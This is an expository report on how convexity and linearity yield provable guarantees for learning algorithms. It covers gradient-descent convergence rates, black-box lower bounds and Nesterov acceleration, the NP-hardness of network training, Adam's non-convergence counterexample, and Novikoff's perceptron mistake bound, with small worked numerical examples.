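# Linear systems and convexity as sources of guarantees for learning algorithms

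## What a guarantee about a learning algorithm says

In machine learning, a guarantee is a theorem about what a learning algorithm will achieve, provable before the algorithm runs. Every guarantee says that if the problem has certain properties, the algorithm's result will have certain others. Many guarantees rely on convexity, linearity or both. Convexity means, roughly, that the quantity being minimised has the shape of a bowl, with no separate valleys where the search could get stuck. Linearity means that outputs are weighted sums. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, researchers built large parts of optimisation, classification and automatic control on these two properties. Deep neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, are not linear, and training them is not a convex problem, so the older theorems do not directly apply. This report examines when the conditions of a guarantee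 hold and what can still be proved when they fail.

### Parameters, data and the objective

A model is a formula that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. The training data are examples that each pair an input with a target, the output the model should give. New data are examples not used in training. The objective, or loss, is a number that depends on the parameters and is large when the model's outputs are far from the targets. Training tries to make the loss small by adjusting the parameters.

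The smallest case has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the model w·x, whose only parameter is the weight w. With squared error, the objective is (w − 1)², which equals 0 at w = 1 and grows on both sides.

The gradient is the list of the objective's slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small way in the opposite direction, and the step size sets how far they move each time. The Hessian is the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the objective's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the objective bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. For (w − 1)², the gradient is 2(w − 1) and the Hessian is the single number 2 for every w.

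### Three separate promises

An optimisation guarantee covers only the training data, and means that the algorithm brings the objective to its lowest possible value or within a stated distance of it. A generalisation guarantee means that the trained model does well on average on new examples from the same source as the training data. A guarantee for every input means that the trained system's output meets a stated requirement for each input in a stated set, rather than on average.

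Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, put optimisation and generalisation into one inequality. Write L̂ for a model's average loss on the training examples and L for its expected loss on a new example. The optimisation error is the gap between L̂ for the trained model and the lowest L̂ that any model of the same class can reach. The statistical error is the largest difference between L and L̂ over all models in the class. Now compare the trained model with any fixed rival from the class:

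- Replacing L by L̂ for the trained model costs at most one statistical error.
- Passing from the trained model to the rival, on the training data, costs at most the optimisation error.
- Replacing L̂ by L for the rival costs at most one more statistical error.

Adding these up gives

L(trained model) ≤ L(rival) + optimisation error + 2 × statistical error.

If even the best model in the class performs poorly, the total loss includes a further term, the approximation error, which neither better training nor more data can remove. Because the terms add, proving that one is small does not show that the others are. This is easy to overlook because a theorem about one term often takes another for granted. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) notes that work on generalisation often assumes that training has found a global minimum (a point where the objective takes its lowest possible value),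 while work on optimisation usually does not consider new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise argues that approximation, optimisation and generalisation are each insufficient alone.

The one-example problem shows that successful optimisation does not guarantee generalisation. At w = 1 the objective is 0, so optimisation has succeeded completely, and the trained model returns its input unchanged. If the true rule is y = x, the model is right for every input. But the rule y = x² fits the training example equally well, and under that rule the model wrongly predicts 3 at input 3, where the right answer is 9. No improvement in the training algorithm could correct this. A generalisation guarantee needs an assumption about how the training data relate to new data (usually that both are independent draws from one source) and enough examples for the class of models.

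A model with good average performance can still make a large error on a particular input. Suppose the rule is still y = x², and 999 in 1,000 new inputs are 0 or 1 while the remaining one is 3. The model makes no error at 0 or 1 but is off by 6 at 3. Its squared error there is 36, so its expected loss is only 0.036. An input that never occurs in the source of the data, such as 50, has no effect on the expected loss, although somebody may give it to the system later.

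Conversely, a model can meet a requirement on every input without having learned anything. For example, a model that always returns 0 satisfies the requirement "the output never exceeds 10 in size". A guarantee for every input is therefore only as useful as its requirement, and writing a requirement that captures acceptable behaviour can be harder than proving that a model meets it.

### Convex sets and convex functions

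A set C is convex if, for any two points x and y in C and any number λ between 0 and 1,

λx + (1 − λ)y also lies in C.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a segment between opposite sides crosses the hole.

A function f is convex if, for the same x, y and λ,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

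The left side is the value of the function at a point between x and y. The right side is the height, at that point, of the straight line that joins the two values. A convex function therefore never rises above its chords. For a function with a gradient, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give an equivalent condition:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y,

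where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. The function lies on or above each of its tangents. Bubeck (2015), in *Convex Optimization*, traces the success of algorithms for convex problems to this passage from local to global. The gradient at x describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and yet under convexity it yields a lower bound on the function everywhere. One consequence is that every local minimum (a point lowest only among its neighbours) is a global minimum, and the classical proofs about the speed of gradient descent start from the same inequality.

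Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that the Hessian of a convex function has no negative eigenvalue at any point. Another way to rule out convexity is therefore to find a single point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

A convex optimisation problem needs both a convex function and a convex set of permitted parameters. For example, the function (x − 0.5)² is convex, but the permitted set x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1 is not. The best permitted point is x = 1, with value 0.25. A search that starts on the left stops at x = −1, with value 2.25, because no small permitted move improves on it. This false minimum exists only because of the gap in the permitted set.

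Strong convexity adds a minimum amount of curvature. For some fixed number μ > 0,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y,

where ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two points. The function now rises above each tangent at least as fast as a parabola of curvature μ, and every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ. The objective (w − 1)² satisfies this with μ = 2. The function x⁴ is convex and has only one minimum, but it is not strongly convex, because its curvature falls to zero at x = 0.

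According to Bandeira and colleagues, a convex function has no minimum point, one, or infinitely many, and these points always form a convex set, while a strongly convex function has exactly one. For the model (a + b)·x on the same training example, the objective (a + b − 1)² is convex and equals 0 along the entire line a + b = 1. Moving along that line changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the objective has zero curvature in that direction. Garrigos and Gower show that, in general, a squared-error objective for a model of this kind is strongly convex exactly when no two parameter settings give the same predictions on the training inputs.

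Adding (μ/2) times the sum of the squared parameters to a convex objective makes it strongly convex. Statisticians call this ridge regularisation. The new objective is guaranteed to have a single minimum, but that point generally does not minimise the original objective. With μ = 1 in the example just given, the unique minimum is a = b = 0.4, and the trained model outputs 0.8 at input 1, where the target is 1.

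### Linear in the inputs, in the parameters, or in time

The word "linear" has three meanings in this subject, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. A model is linear in its inputs if its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It is linear in its parameters if its output is a weighted sum with the parameters as weights, however complicated the features (the quantities that those weights multiply) may be. A model can have either property without the other:

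| Model | Linear in the input x | Linear in the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w·x | yes | yes |
| a·x + b·x² | no | yes |
| u·v·x | yes | no |
| v·max(0, u·x) | no | no |

The last row is a neural network with a single hidden unit, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero.

For training, the useful property is linearity in the parameters. If the parameters move along a straight line at constant speed, so does each prediction. Squared error is convex in the prediction, so the objective also satisfies the chord inequality in the parameters. The same argument works for any loss that is convex in the prediction, however complex the features are. Linearity in the inputs is not enough, as the model u·v·x will show.

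Linearity in time belongs to systems that change from moment to moment. A linear dynamical system follows the rule

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·c(t),

where s(t) is the state at time t (the position and speed of a vehicle, for instance), c(t) is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. Since the same matrices act on every state, an engineer can often establish from the matrices alone how the system will behave from every starting state, which is the idea behind the stability theory of linear control. That is a guarantee for every input, and it requires no average over typical cases.

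The future state of a linear system can be nonlinear in the parameters of its controller. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is Ax + Bu, and the control input u is kx, where k is the parameter to learn. Each step then multiplies the state by A + Bk, so the state after t steps is (A + Bk)ᵗ times the starting state. This is linear in the starting state but a polynomial of degree t in k.

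### The smallest two-layer network

Suppose we replace the single weight w with a product of two weights, u and v. The model u·v·x multiplies its input by u and the result by v, so it is a two-layer network with one unit in each layer. It can compute exactly the same functions as w·x, because u = w and v = 1 gives the same function for any w. On the training example with input 1 and target 1, its objective is (uv − 1)². *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses the same example, with a factor of ½ in front of the objective, to introduce larger networks.

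The objective (uv − 1)² is not convex in (u, v). It equals 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). If it were convex, its value at the midpoint would be at most the average of its values at the two endpoints, which is 0.

The midpoint is also a place where gradient descent can stall. The gradient of (uv − 1)² has the two components 2v(uv − 1) and 2u(uv − 1), and both are 0 at the origin. The Hessian there is

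| | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **u** | 0 | −2 |
| **v** | −2 | 0 |

with eigenvalues 2 and −2. (With the factor of ½ they would be 1 and −1.) The eigenvalue −2 belongs to the direction in which u and v grow together: at (0.1, 0.1) the loss has fallen to 0.9801. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction in which they move apart, and at (0.1, −0.1) the loss has risen to 1.0201. A point of zero gradient from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others is a saddle point.

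The global minima of (uv − 1)² are the points with uv = 1, which form the two branches of a hyperbola, whereas the minima of (a + b − 1)² form a line. Both models have a redundant parameter, but only the first has a non-convex objective, because it multiplies its parameters. The minima on the hyperbola also differ in sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). *Product-Stability* (2026) derives the sharpness at the minima of any loss that depends on a product of two parameters, and for this objective the formula gives 2(u² + v²). The sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two settings define the same function.

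In terms of the product z = uv, the loss is (z − 1)², which is still convex. Lejay and colleagues make the same point about linear networks of any size. If the training inputs uniquely determine the best linear map, the loss is strictly convex in the product of all the weight matrices, and the difficulty arises when training adjusts the matrices separately. Convexity is therefore a property of the objective together with a choice of parameters, not of the task or the set of functions that a model can compute.

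A theorem that assumes a convex objective applies to (w − 1)² but not to (uv − 1)². This does not prove that training on (uv − 1)² will fail. Lejay and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent on this objective keeps u² − v² constant. A start at (2, 0) has u² − v² = 4, so it cannot end at the origin, where the difference is 0. It ends near (2.06, 0.49), with loss 0. A start at (1, −1) moves straight to the origin and stays there, with loss 1. The starts that lead to the origin all lie on the line v = −u, and a small random disturbance moves the parameters off that line.

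A different condition can replace convexity here. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves that in two-layer linear networks, every local minimum of the squared error is global and every saddle point is strict, meaning that the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue, so the error decreases in some direction. This condition is more fragile than convexity because it can fail when a third factor is added. In the model u·v·r·x, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the saddle there is not strict.

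## Convex optimisation, 1950s to 1990s

Anyone who trains a model on a convex objective can work out beforehand how many steps will be enough for a given accuracy. Bubeck traces gradient descent to Cauchy in 1847, but most proofs of these step bounds date from the second half of the twentieth century. They cover only the guarantee about optimisation. In this section, x is the list of all parameters, f is the objective, x* is a global minimum and f* is the value of f there. The gap f(x) − f* is the optimisation error at x.

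### Why a zero gradient is enough

Every local minimum of a differentiable convex function f is a global minimum. If the gradient at x is zero, the tangent inequality from the previous section, f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x), gives f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so x is a global minimum. The gradient must be zero at any local minimum, because otherwise a small move against the gradient would lower f.

Bubeck gives a proof that also covers functions with corners and searches within a convex set. Let x be a local minimum and y any other permitted point. For a small enough λ > 0, the point (1 − λ)x + λy is so close to x that f cannot be lower there. The chord inequality then gives

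f(x) ≤ f((1 − λ)x + λy) ≤ (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y).

Subtracting (1 − λ)f(x) from both ends and dividing by λ leaves f(x) ≤ f(y).

The two-layer objective (uv − 1)² has no such protection, as its saddle point at the origin shows.

### How many steps gradient descent takes

Convexity settles where gradient descent can come to rest, but not how long it takes to get there. That depends on a few more numbers:

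- T is the number of steps.
- D is the distance from the starting point to x*.
- L limits how quickly the gradient changes: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit smooth. If f has a Hessian, none of its eigenvalues exceeds L. (In the previous section L stood for the expected loss, which plays no part here.)
- μ is the minimum curvature of a strongly convex function.
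- G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient.

| Convex objective | Step size | Upper bound on the gap after T steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth | 1/L | LD²/(2T) |
| Smooth and strongly convex | 1/L | (1 − μ/L)ᵀ × the initial gap |
| Possibly non-smooth, gradients no longer than G | D/(G√T) | DG/√T, at the average of the points visited |

In the smooth case, write g for the gradient at the current point x, and x⁺ = x − g/L for the next point. Smoothness guarantees that the step lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). The tangent inequality gives f(x) − f* ≤ g·(x − x*). Together,

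f(x⁺) − f* ≤ g·(x − x*) − ‖g‖²/(2L) = (L/2)(‖x − x*‖² − ‖x⁺ − x*‖²).

The right side is L/2 times the drop in squared distance to the minimum. Over T steps, these drops add up to at most D², so the gaps add up to at most LD²/2. Since the gap never grows, the final gap is no larger than the average, which is at most LD²/(2T). Bubeck uses a different proof to get a bound of the same form, with a constant four times as large.

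Strong convexity adds a lower limit on the gradient. The parabola f(x) + g·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² lies on or below f, and its lowest value is f(x) − ‖g‖²/(2μ). Hence

f(x) − f* ≤ ‖g‖²/(2μ).

A large gap implies a large gradient, which implies a large drop. Each step reduces the gap by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), which is at least μ/L times the gap, so the new gap is at most (1 − μ/L) times the old one.

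A least-squares problem with two weights, a and b, shows what the ratio L/μ means in practice. One training example has inputs 1 and 0 and target 1. The other has inputs 0 and 10 and target 10. Half the squared error is

½(a − 1)² + 50(b − 1)²,

with curvature 1 along a and 100 along b, so μ = 1 and L = 100. At step size 1/100, gradient descent corrects b in a single step, but the error in a shrinks only by a factor of 0.99 per step. A thousandfold reduction takes about 690 steps. Larger steps would speed up a, but only within limits. Above 2/100 the error in b grows, and at 0.03 it doubles and changes sign at every step.

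The slowness here comes from the choice of units. Recording the second input in units ten times as large, so that it reads 1 instead of 10, makes both curvatures equal 1, and a single step of size 1 then solves the problem.

### The proof for functions with corners

The function |w − 1| has a corner at its minimum, and its slope stays at 1 or −1 however close w comes. No finite L exists. At a corner, a subgradient takes the place of the gradient: any vector g that satisfies f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) for all y. The proof in Bubeck tracks the distance to x*, with η for the step size:

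1. The update is x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t. Expanding the square gives ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² = ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2ηg_t·(x_t − x*) + η²‖g_t‖².
2. By convexity, g_t·(x_t − x*) is at least f(x_t) − f*, and ‖g_t‖ is at most G. Therefore 2η(f(x_t) − f*) ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² + η²G².
3. Add these inequalities over all T steps. The intermediate distances cancel, and 2η times the sum of the gaps is at most D² + Tη²G².
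4. Divide by 2ηT. The average gap is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.
5. Choose η = D/(G√T). Each of the two terms becomes DG/(2√T), so the average gap is at most DG/√T.
6. By convexity, the value of f at the average of the points is no larger than the average of its values. The averaged point therefore has a gap of at most DG/√T.

If the parameters must stay in a convex set, the algorithm moves back to the nearest permitted point after each step. This move never increases the distance to x*, so the same proof applies.

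Without the averaging in step 6, the method may not converge. On f(w) = |w|, a run that starts at 0.05 with step size 0.1 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, but the average of its points tends to 0. Bounds for the last point depend on the step-size schedule and have proved relevant to large networks. Setting the step size also requires choosing T in advance. According to Bubeck, using D/(G√t) at step t removes that requirement but introduces a logarithmic factor.

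The same bound also holds for the expected gap when each g_t is a random estimate that is correct on average, with G² now limiting the estimate's expected squared length. This covers training that computes each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, a kind of method that goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951.

None of these bounds contains the number of parameters. Bubeck finds this astonishing for the non-smooth case, though he warns that D and G may grow with the dimension. With L = D = G = 1 and a target gap of 0.001, the smooth bound is 500 steps, while the non-smooth bound is a million.

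### Certificates after the run

A rate is only as accurate as the values of L, μ, D and G used in it, and users rarely know D because it depends on where the minimum lies. A certificate is a quantity that users can compute after the run, without knowing D, to prove a bound on the gap, whatever algorithm produced the point. The inequality f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ) provides one. In the least-squares example μ = 1, so a point where the gradient has length 0.01 is at most 0.00005 above the minimum.

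For problems with constraints, the usual certificate is a duality gap. Suppose the task is to minimise f(x) subject to h(x) ≤ 0. For any number λ ≥ 0, let q(λ) be the lowest value of f(x) + λh(x) over all x, permitted or not. At a permitted point the added term is zero or negative, so q(λ) cannot exceed f*. It follows that

f(x) − f* ≤ f(x) − q(λ),

and the right side, the duality gap, contains only computable numbers.

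For example, suppose a program must minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, so h(x) = 1 − x. The expression x² + λ(1 − x) is lowest at x = λ/2, so q(λ) = λ − λ²/4. If the program returns x = 1.1 and λ = 1.8, then f(x) = 1.21 and q(λ) = 0.99, so the returned value is at most 1.21 − 0.99 = 0.22 too high. Anyone can check this bound with two lines of arithmetic, without trusting the program. The true minimum is 1, so the returned value is in fact 0.21 too high.

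The inequality q(λ) ≤ f* holds without convexity, but if f and h are convex, computing q(λ) is a convex problem. If, in addition, some point satisfies the constraint strictly and f* is finite, the best λ gives q(λ) = f*. The certified bound on the error of a feasible point x, f(x) − q(λ), can then equal its actual error, f(x) − f*. In a non-convex problem, the best q(λ) may be far below f*, and then even an optimal solution has a large duality gap.

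Many algorithms produce the lower bound as a by-product. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), suitable averages of quantities from the run give a computable bound on the gap for a broad class of convex methods.

### What no gradient method can beat

Asking whether a better algorithm could need fewer steps makes sense only under some restrictions. Gasnikov and colleagues illustrate this with the function ‖x − a‖², which an algorithm that always returns the point a minimises in no steps. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin therefore developed a black-box model in the 1970s and set it out in a 1983 book. In this model, the algorithm submits points and receives the function's value and gradient at each, but has no access to its formula. The algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes on the worst function in a stated class.

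For smooth convex functions, one explicit example gives the lower bound. Take m coordinates and the objective

(L/8)[x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)² + … + (x_{m−1} − x_m)² + x_m²] − (L/4)x₁.

At the starting point 0, only the first component of the gradient differs from zero. Each coordinate interacts only with its neighbours, so each query can bring at most one new coordinate into play. With m = 2T + 1, more than half of the coordinates are still 0 after T queries, whereas at the minimum all of them are positive. Working out the cost of the missing coordinates gives a gap of at least

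3LD²/(32(T + 1)²).

This holds for methods that move only along combinations of the gradients received so far, and for T up to about half the number of parameters. Gasnikov and colleagues explain that for other deterministic methods, the proof constructs the bad function during the run, keeping it consistent with all earlier answers, and gives a bound of the same order. For non-smooth functions, the lower bound is DG/(2(1 + √T)), so no black-box method can improve on DG/√T by more than a constant factor.

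In the smooth case, gradient descent guarantees a gap of order 1/T after T steps, but the lower bound is of order 1/T². The heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1964, was a candidate for matching that bound. It adds a fraction of the previous move to each gradient step. With suitable settings, it achieves the best possible rate on quadratic functions. On some other smooth, strongly convex functions, the same settings make it cycle without converging.

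According to Bubeck, the first optimal methods, by Nemirovski and Yudin, had to search along a plane or a line at each step. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found one that needs only gradients. It first extrapolates from the last two points,

y = x_k + c_k(x_k − x_{k−1}),

and then takes an ordinary gradient step from y, so that x_{k+1} = y − ∇f(y)/L. The coefficient c_k rises towards 1 on a fixed schedule. The gap after T steps is at most 2LD²/(T + 1)², which matches the lower bound except for the constant. In the example with L = D = 1 and a target of 0.001, Nesterov's bound requires 44 steps where gradient descent's requires 500, and no method of the class can guarantee the target in fewer than nine. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) credits Drori with settling the constant in 2017, when he proved that in general no black-box gradient method can improve on the worst case of a variant known as the optimised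 gradient method.

For smooth, strongly convex functions, a version of Nesterov's method lowers the per-step factor in the error bound from 1 − μ/L to 1 − √(μ/L). With curvatures μ = 1 and L = 100, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9, and reducing the bound a thousandfold takes about 66 steps instead of about 690.

Other algorithms need fewer queries to reach high accuracy, but the number depends more on how many parameters there are. The centre-of-gravity method, which Levin and Newman found independently in 1965, keeps a region that must contain the minimum and queries its centre of gravity. The tangent inequality rules out everything on one side of a plane through that point, which is at least 37% of the volume. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but in proportion to the number of parameters, and finding the centre is usually intractable. The ellipsoid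 method needs more queries, but it encloses the region in an ellipsoid, whose centre is easy to compute. Leonid Khachiyan used it in 1979 to prove that linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, can be solved in polynomial time.

Interior-point methods, for which Nesterov and Nemirovski built a general theory between 1988 and 1994, often outperform the "optimal" black-box methods on problems where both apply. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which apply only to algorithms that lack the formulas of the objective and constraints, because interior-point methods use those formulas. Gasnikov and colleagues treat this use of structure as the common theme of Nesterov's work, for which he received the 2026 Gauss Prize.

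### The general problem without convexity

Without convexity, the number of evaluations needed to guarantee a near-minimal value can grow exponentially with the dimension, even if the function's slope is bounded. Suppose f is a function on the n-dimensional unit cube whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. Divide the cube into 10ⁿ cells of side 0.1, and suppose every query returns value 0 and gradient 0. A deterministic algorithm that queries fewer points than there are cells leaves some cell unqueried, and f could have a cone-shaped dip of depth 0.05 there without changing any of the query results. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 therefore takes about 100 evaluations in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

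If the function had been convex, the search would have ended at the first point where the gradient was zero. With the same slope limit, the DG/√T bound shows that 4,000 steps are enough in ten dimensions, since no two points of that cube are more than √10 apart.

Theorems for non-convex objectives usually give weaker guarantees. In the convergence tables of *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025), the convex results concern the gap f(x) − f*, while the non-convex ones concern the length of the gradient, which can also be short near a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

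The hidden dip depends on the algorithm not knowing the formula for f. In neural network training, the algorithm can inspect the network and all the data, but the problem can still be hard. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, proved this in the late 1980s for a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds reproduce every training example is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for all cases of this problem would yield fast algorithms for a vast family of other problems, including famous ones for which nobody has found any.

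The proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training data. Given a set and a list of its subsets, the puzzle asks for a division of the set into two parts such that no listed subset lies wholly in one part. Blum and Rivest build the examples as follows:

- The origin is a positive example.
- Each element of the set has its own input, and the point with a 1 at that input alone is a negative example.
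- Each listed subset gives a positive example, with a 1 at the input of each of its elements.

Each hidden node corresponds to a plane. Suppose two planes bound a quadrant that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each element's point then lies beyond at least one plane, as seen from the origin, which assigns the element to a part. If all elements of a listed subset lay beyond the same plane, their sum would lie beyond it too. But that sum is the subset's positive example, which must be on the origin's side. So a fit yields a valid split, and a similar construction turns any valid split into a fit. Six more examples, in three extra dimensions, rule out the other ways in which the output node could separate the data.

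Abrahamsen and coauthors later sharpened the result in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, showing that deciding whether a network can reach a given training error is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ER is the class of problems that can be efficiently reduced to this second problem. If ER is larger than NP, as most experts expect, network training is not in NP.

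Hardness in the worst case means that every fast algorithm fails on some training sets (assuming, as is widely believed, that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms). The theorem does not show how common those sets are, so it cannot settle alone whether typical network training fails. The sets in the proof encode set splitting problems, and there is no reason to expect a collection of photographs to do the same. For some algorithms the worst case does describe ordinary runs, as *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) points out. The ellipsoid method seems to be one of them. Bubeck reports that it is almost never used, because its region shrinks at essentially the worst-case rate on every problem.

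The hardness also depends on the choice of network. Blum and Rivest consider a variant whose output node checks whether the two hidden nodes disagree, and training it is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But a single threshold node can fit any data this variant can if it also receives all products of pairs of the original inputs. This is because two weighted sums have opposite signs exactly when their product is negative, and that product is a weighted sum of the single node's inputs. The single-node model has more parameters but is easier to train, because it is linear in them and linear programming can fit it in polynomial time.

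### Where the convex promise stops

The bounds above assume that a minimum exists, and a convex function may have none. The loss log(1 + e^(−w)) decreases towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so D has no value. Part of the guarantee survives, because the proof for smooth functions still works if any fixed point z replaces x*:

f(x_T) ≤ f(z) + L‖x₀ − z‖²/(2T).

For this loss, L = 1/4. If the parameter starts at 0, setting z = log T shows that the loss after 1,000 steps is at most about 0.007. The loss approaches its lower limit while the parameter grows without bound.

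An algorithm can fail even on a convex problem. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2015, is among the most popular methods for training neural networks. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the parameter by −α·m/√v, where α is the step size. Two numbers between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, set how slowly the weight on older gradients decays in m and v. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found a convex problem with a single parameter on which Adam converges to the worst possible point.

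In their online problem, the algorithm picks a point in each round and only then receives that round's loss function. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight. Steps 1 to 5 of the proof for functions with corners still hold when f changes between rounds, so they also show that the average regret of gradient descent is at most DG/√T, where D is now an upper limit on the distance between any two permitted points. This bound tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

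In the counterexample, the parameter x lies between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat in the order Cx, −x, −x, with C > 2. Three rounds add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed point is −1. Take C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, one of the cases that Reddi and colleagues treat, and let α be the step size. Once the running average of squared slopes has settled into its cycle, the slope of 3 moves x down by only about 1.05α, because Adam divides the slope by the square root of that average, which the same slope has just increased. The two slopes of −1 then move x up by 0.76α and 0.97α, so x rises over each cycle and ends at +1. Plain gradient descent would move x down by 3α and up by 2α, for a net movement towards −1.

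Kingma and Ba published a convergence proof for Adam, but Reddi and colleagues showed that it relied on a false assumption, that Adam's effective step size never increases. The step size increases whenever v, the running average of squared gradients, falls fast enough. Reddi and colleagues' replacement, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, traced a gap in the AMSGrad proof to a step that treats changing parameters as equal, and supplied a corrected proof.

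The failure can occur at settings used in practice. Reddi and colleagues construct a bad convex problem for every fixed pair with β₁ < √β₂. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) notes that the published settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95) meet this condition. The paper extends the result to every fixed pair, with slopes never larger than 3, and to the related optimisers AdamW and Muon. For Adam, the failure persists even when the losses are drawn at random instead of in a fixed order.

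Those large models nevertheless trained successfully. As in Blum and Rivest's theorem, the algorithm is fixed first, and a mathematician then constructs a problem on which Adam fails to converge with the given β₁ and β₂. Heilman and Mohanty cite work showing that if the problem is fixed first, some choice of β₁ and β₂ makes Adam converge.

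## Linear classifiers and convex losses, 1957 to 2010

A classifier assigns each input to a class, and its users judge it by how many inputs it gets wrong. That count is not a convex function of the parameters, so the step bounds for convex optimisation do not apply to it. Researchers still found ways to bound the errors of linear classifiers, mostly by working with a convex quantity related to the count.

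A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes w·x + b from the input x, where w is a list of weights and b is a threshold. It outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the two outputs is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If y is the correct label, the classifier is right exactly when y(w·x + b) is positive.

### The perceptron's mistake bound

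The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) describes its learning rule. The weights w start at zero, and the examples arrive one at a time. If the current weights misclassify an example x with label y, the algorithm adds yx to w; otherwise, it leaves w unchanged. An extra input that always equals 1 can replace the threshold b, so b is omitted here. Each update is a step of size 1 against a subgradient of the convex loss max(0, −y w·x).

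In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved a limit on the number of updates. Suppose that no input is longer than R, and that some direction u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example, with γ > 0. The boundary perpendicular to u then separates the classes, and no example lies closer to it than γ. This distance is the margin. The perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, for the following reasons:

1. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises u·w by y(u·x), and so by at least γ. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mγ.
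2. The squared length of the new weights is ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the old weights got this example wrong. Each mistake therefore adds at most R², and after M mistakes ‖w‖ is at most R√M.
3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

Take a positive example at (1, 3) and a negative one at (−1, 2), presented in turn. The direction (1, 0) gives the largest margin, γ = 1, and R² = 10, so the perceptron can make at most ten mistakes. Counting an output of exactly 0 as a mistake, it makes five:

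| Mistake | Example | Weights afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 4 | (1, 3) | (4, 2) |
| 5 | (−1, 2) | (5, 0) |

The weights (5, 0) classify both examples correctly, so the algorithm makes no further changes to them. If the first coordinates were 0.1 and −0.1, the margin would shrink to 0.1 and the bound would be 901. The bound does not include the number of inputs or the length of the sequence, and it holds for any order of the examples.

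If no boundary separates the classes, the perceptron never converges, but Mohri and Rostamizadeh show a weaker bound on its mistakes. For any unit vector u and any γ > 0, the hinge loss of an example x with label y is max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/γ), which is zero if the example lies on the correct side at a distance of at least γ. The perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √H)² mistakes, where H is the total hinge loss over the rounds in which it errs. If the point (1, 3) appears once with the wrong label in the sequence above, its hinge loss is 2, and the bound rises from 10 to about 21.

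A mistake bound covers only the examples in the sequence. To get a guarantee about new data, Mohri and Rostamizadeh add the assumption that the T examples are independent draws from one source. They then choose among all the weight vectors that the perceptron passed through, judging each by its errors on later examples, with a penalty if few came later. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier's error rate on new examples is at most

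M/T + 6√(log(2(T + 1)/δ)/T).

With at most ten mistakes and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 22% after 10,000 examples and 2.5% after a million. Nearly all of both figures comes from the second term, which is due to the sampling rather than the perceptron.

*Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) extends Novikoff's argument to problems with many classes, replacing the vector w with a matrix of weights.

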